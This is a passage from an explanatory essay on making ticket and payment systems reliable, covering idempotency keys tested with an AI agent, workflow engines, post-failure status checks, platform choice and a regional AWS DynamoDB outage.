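A payment service can protect its users in a similar way by accepting keys. Li tested GPT-5.6 Sol in four agent programs. When the service accepted keys for only a few actions, the model caused duplicates in 35 to 37 per cent of the episodes with these faults. When Li changed only the service, so that every action accepted a key, the model caused no duplicates in any of the four programs.

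Workflow engines take over more of the job. They are programs that run a task step by step and record each step as it finishes. For a ticket sale, the steps might be to reserve the seat, charge the card and send the email. If the shop crashes after the charge is recorded, the engine resumes with the email. If it crashes after the charge but before the record, the engine sends the charge again, so the card service still has to accept a key. The owner doesn't have to design the recovery, but someone has to connect the two services correctly.

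Keys alone don't show what happened to an unanswered request, either. The software tested in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) records each action before sending it, and checks its status with the service after a failure. Without that check, some outcomes stayed uncertain. A good platform for the ticket shop would therefore prevent a second charge and check whether the first one went through, so that Anna gets either her ticket or her money back.

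Somebody still has to choose the platform, even if it is a good one. Goldfarb points out that a company choosing an AI vendor also lets the vendor make some decisions about what matters. The same applies to a ticketing platform, which might hold unpaid seats for ten minutes because that suits most of its customers, or allow overselling because it earns a fee on every sale. The owner can judge those settings if the platform explains them in plain words. An agent could compare the technical guarantees if it checks for them.

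When thousands of businesses rely on the same few designers, one mistake can hit them all at once. The race condition at AWS affected every customer who needed to reach DynamoDB in that region, and for nearly three hours they couldn't even open a support case. Three hours is only about 0.03 per cent of a year, and a shop owner who ran a database alone and was asleep when it failed could easily lose more time. Customers who had decided beforehand that it was worth keeping copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies during the outage, though updates to and from the affected region were delayed.
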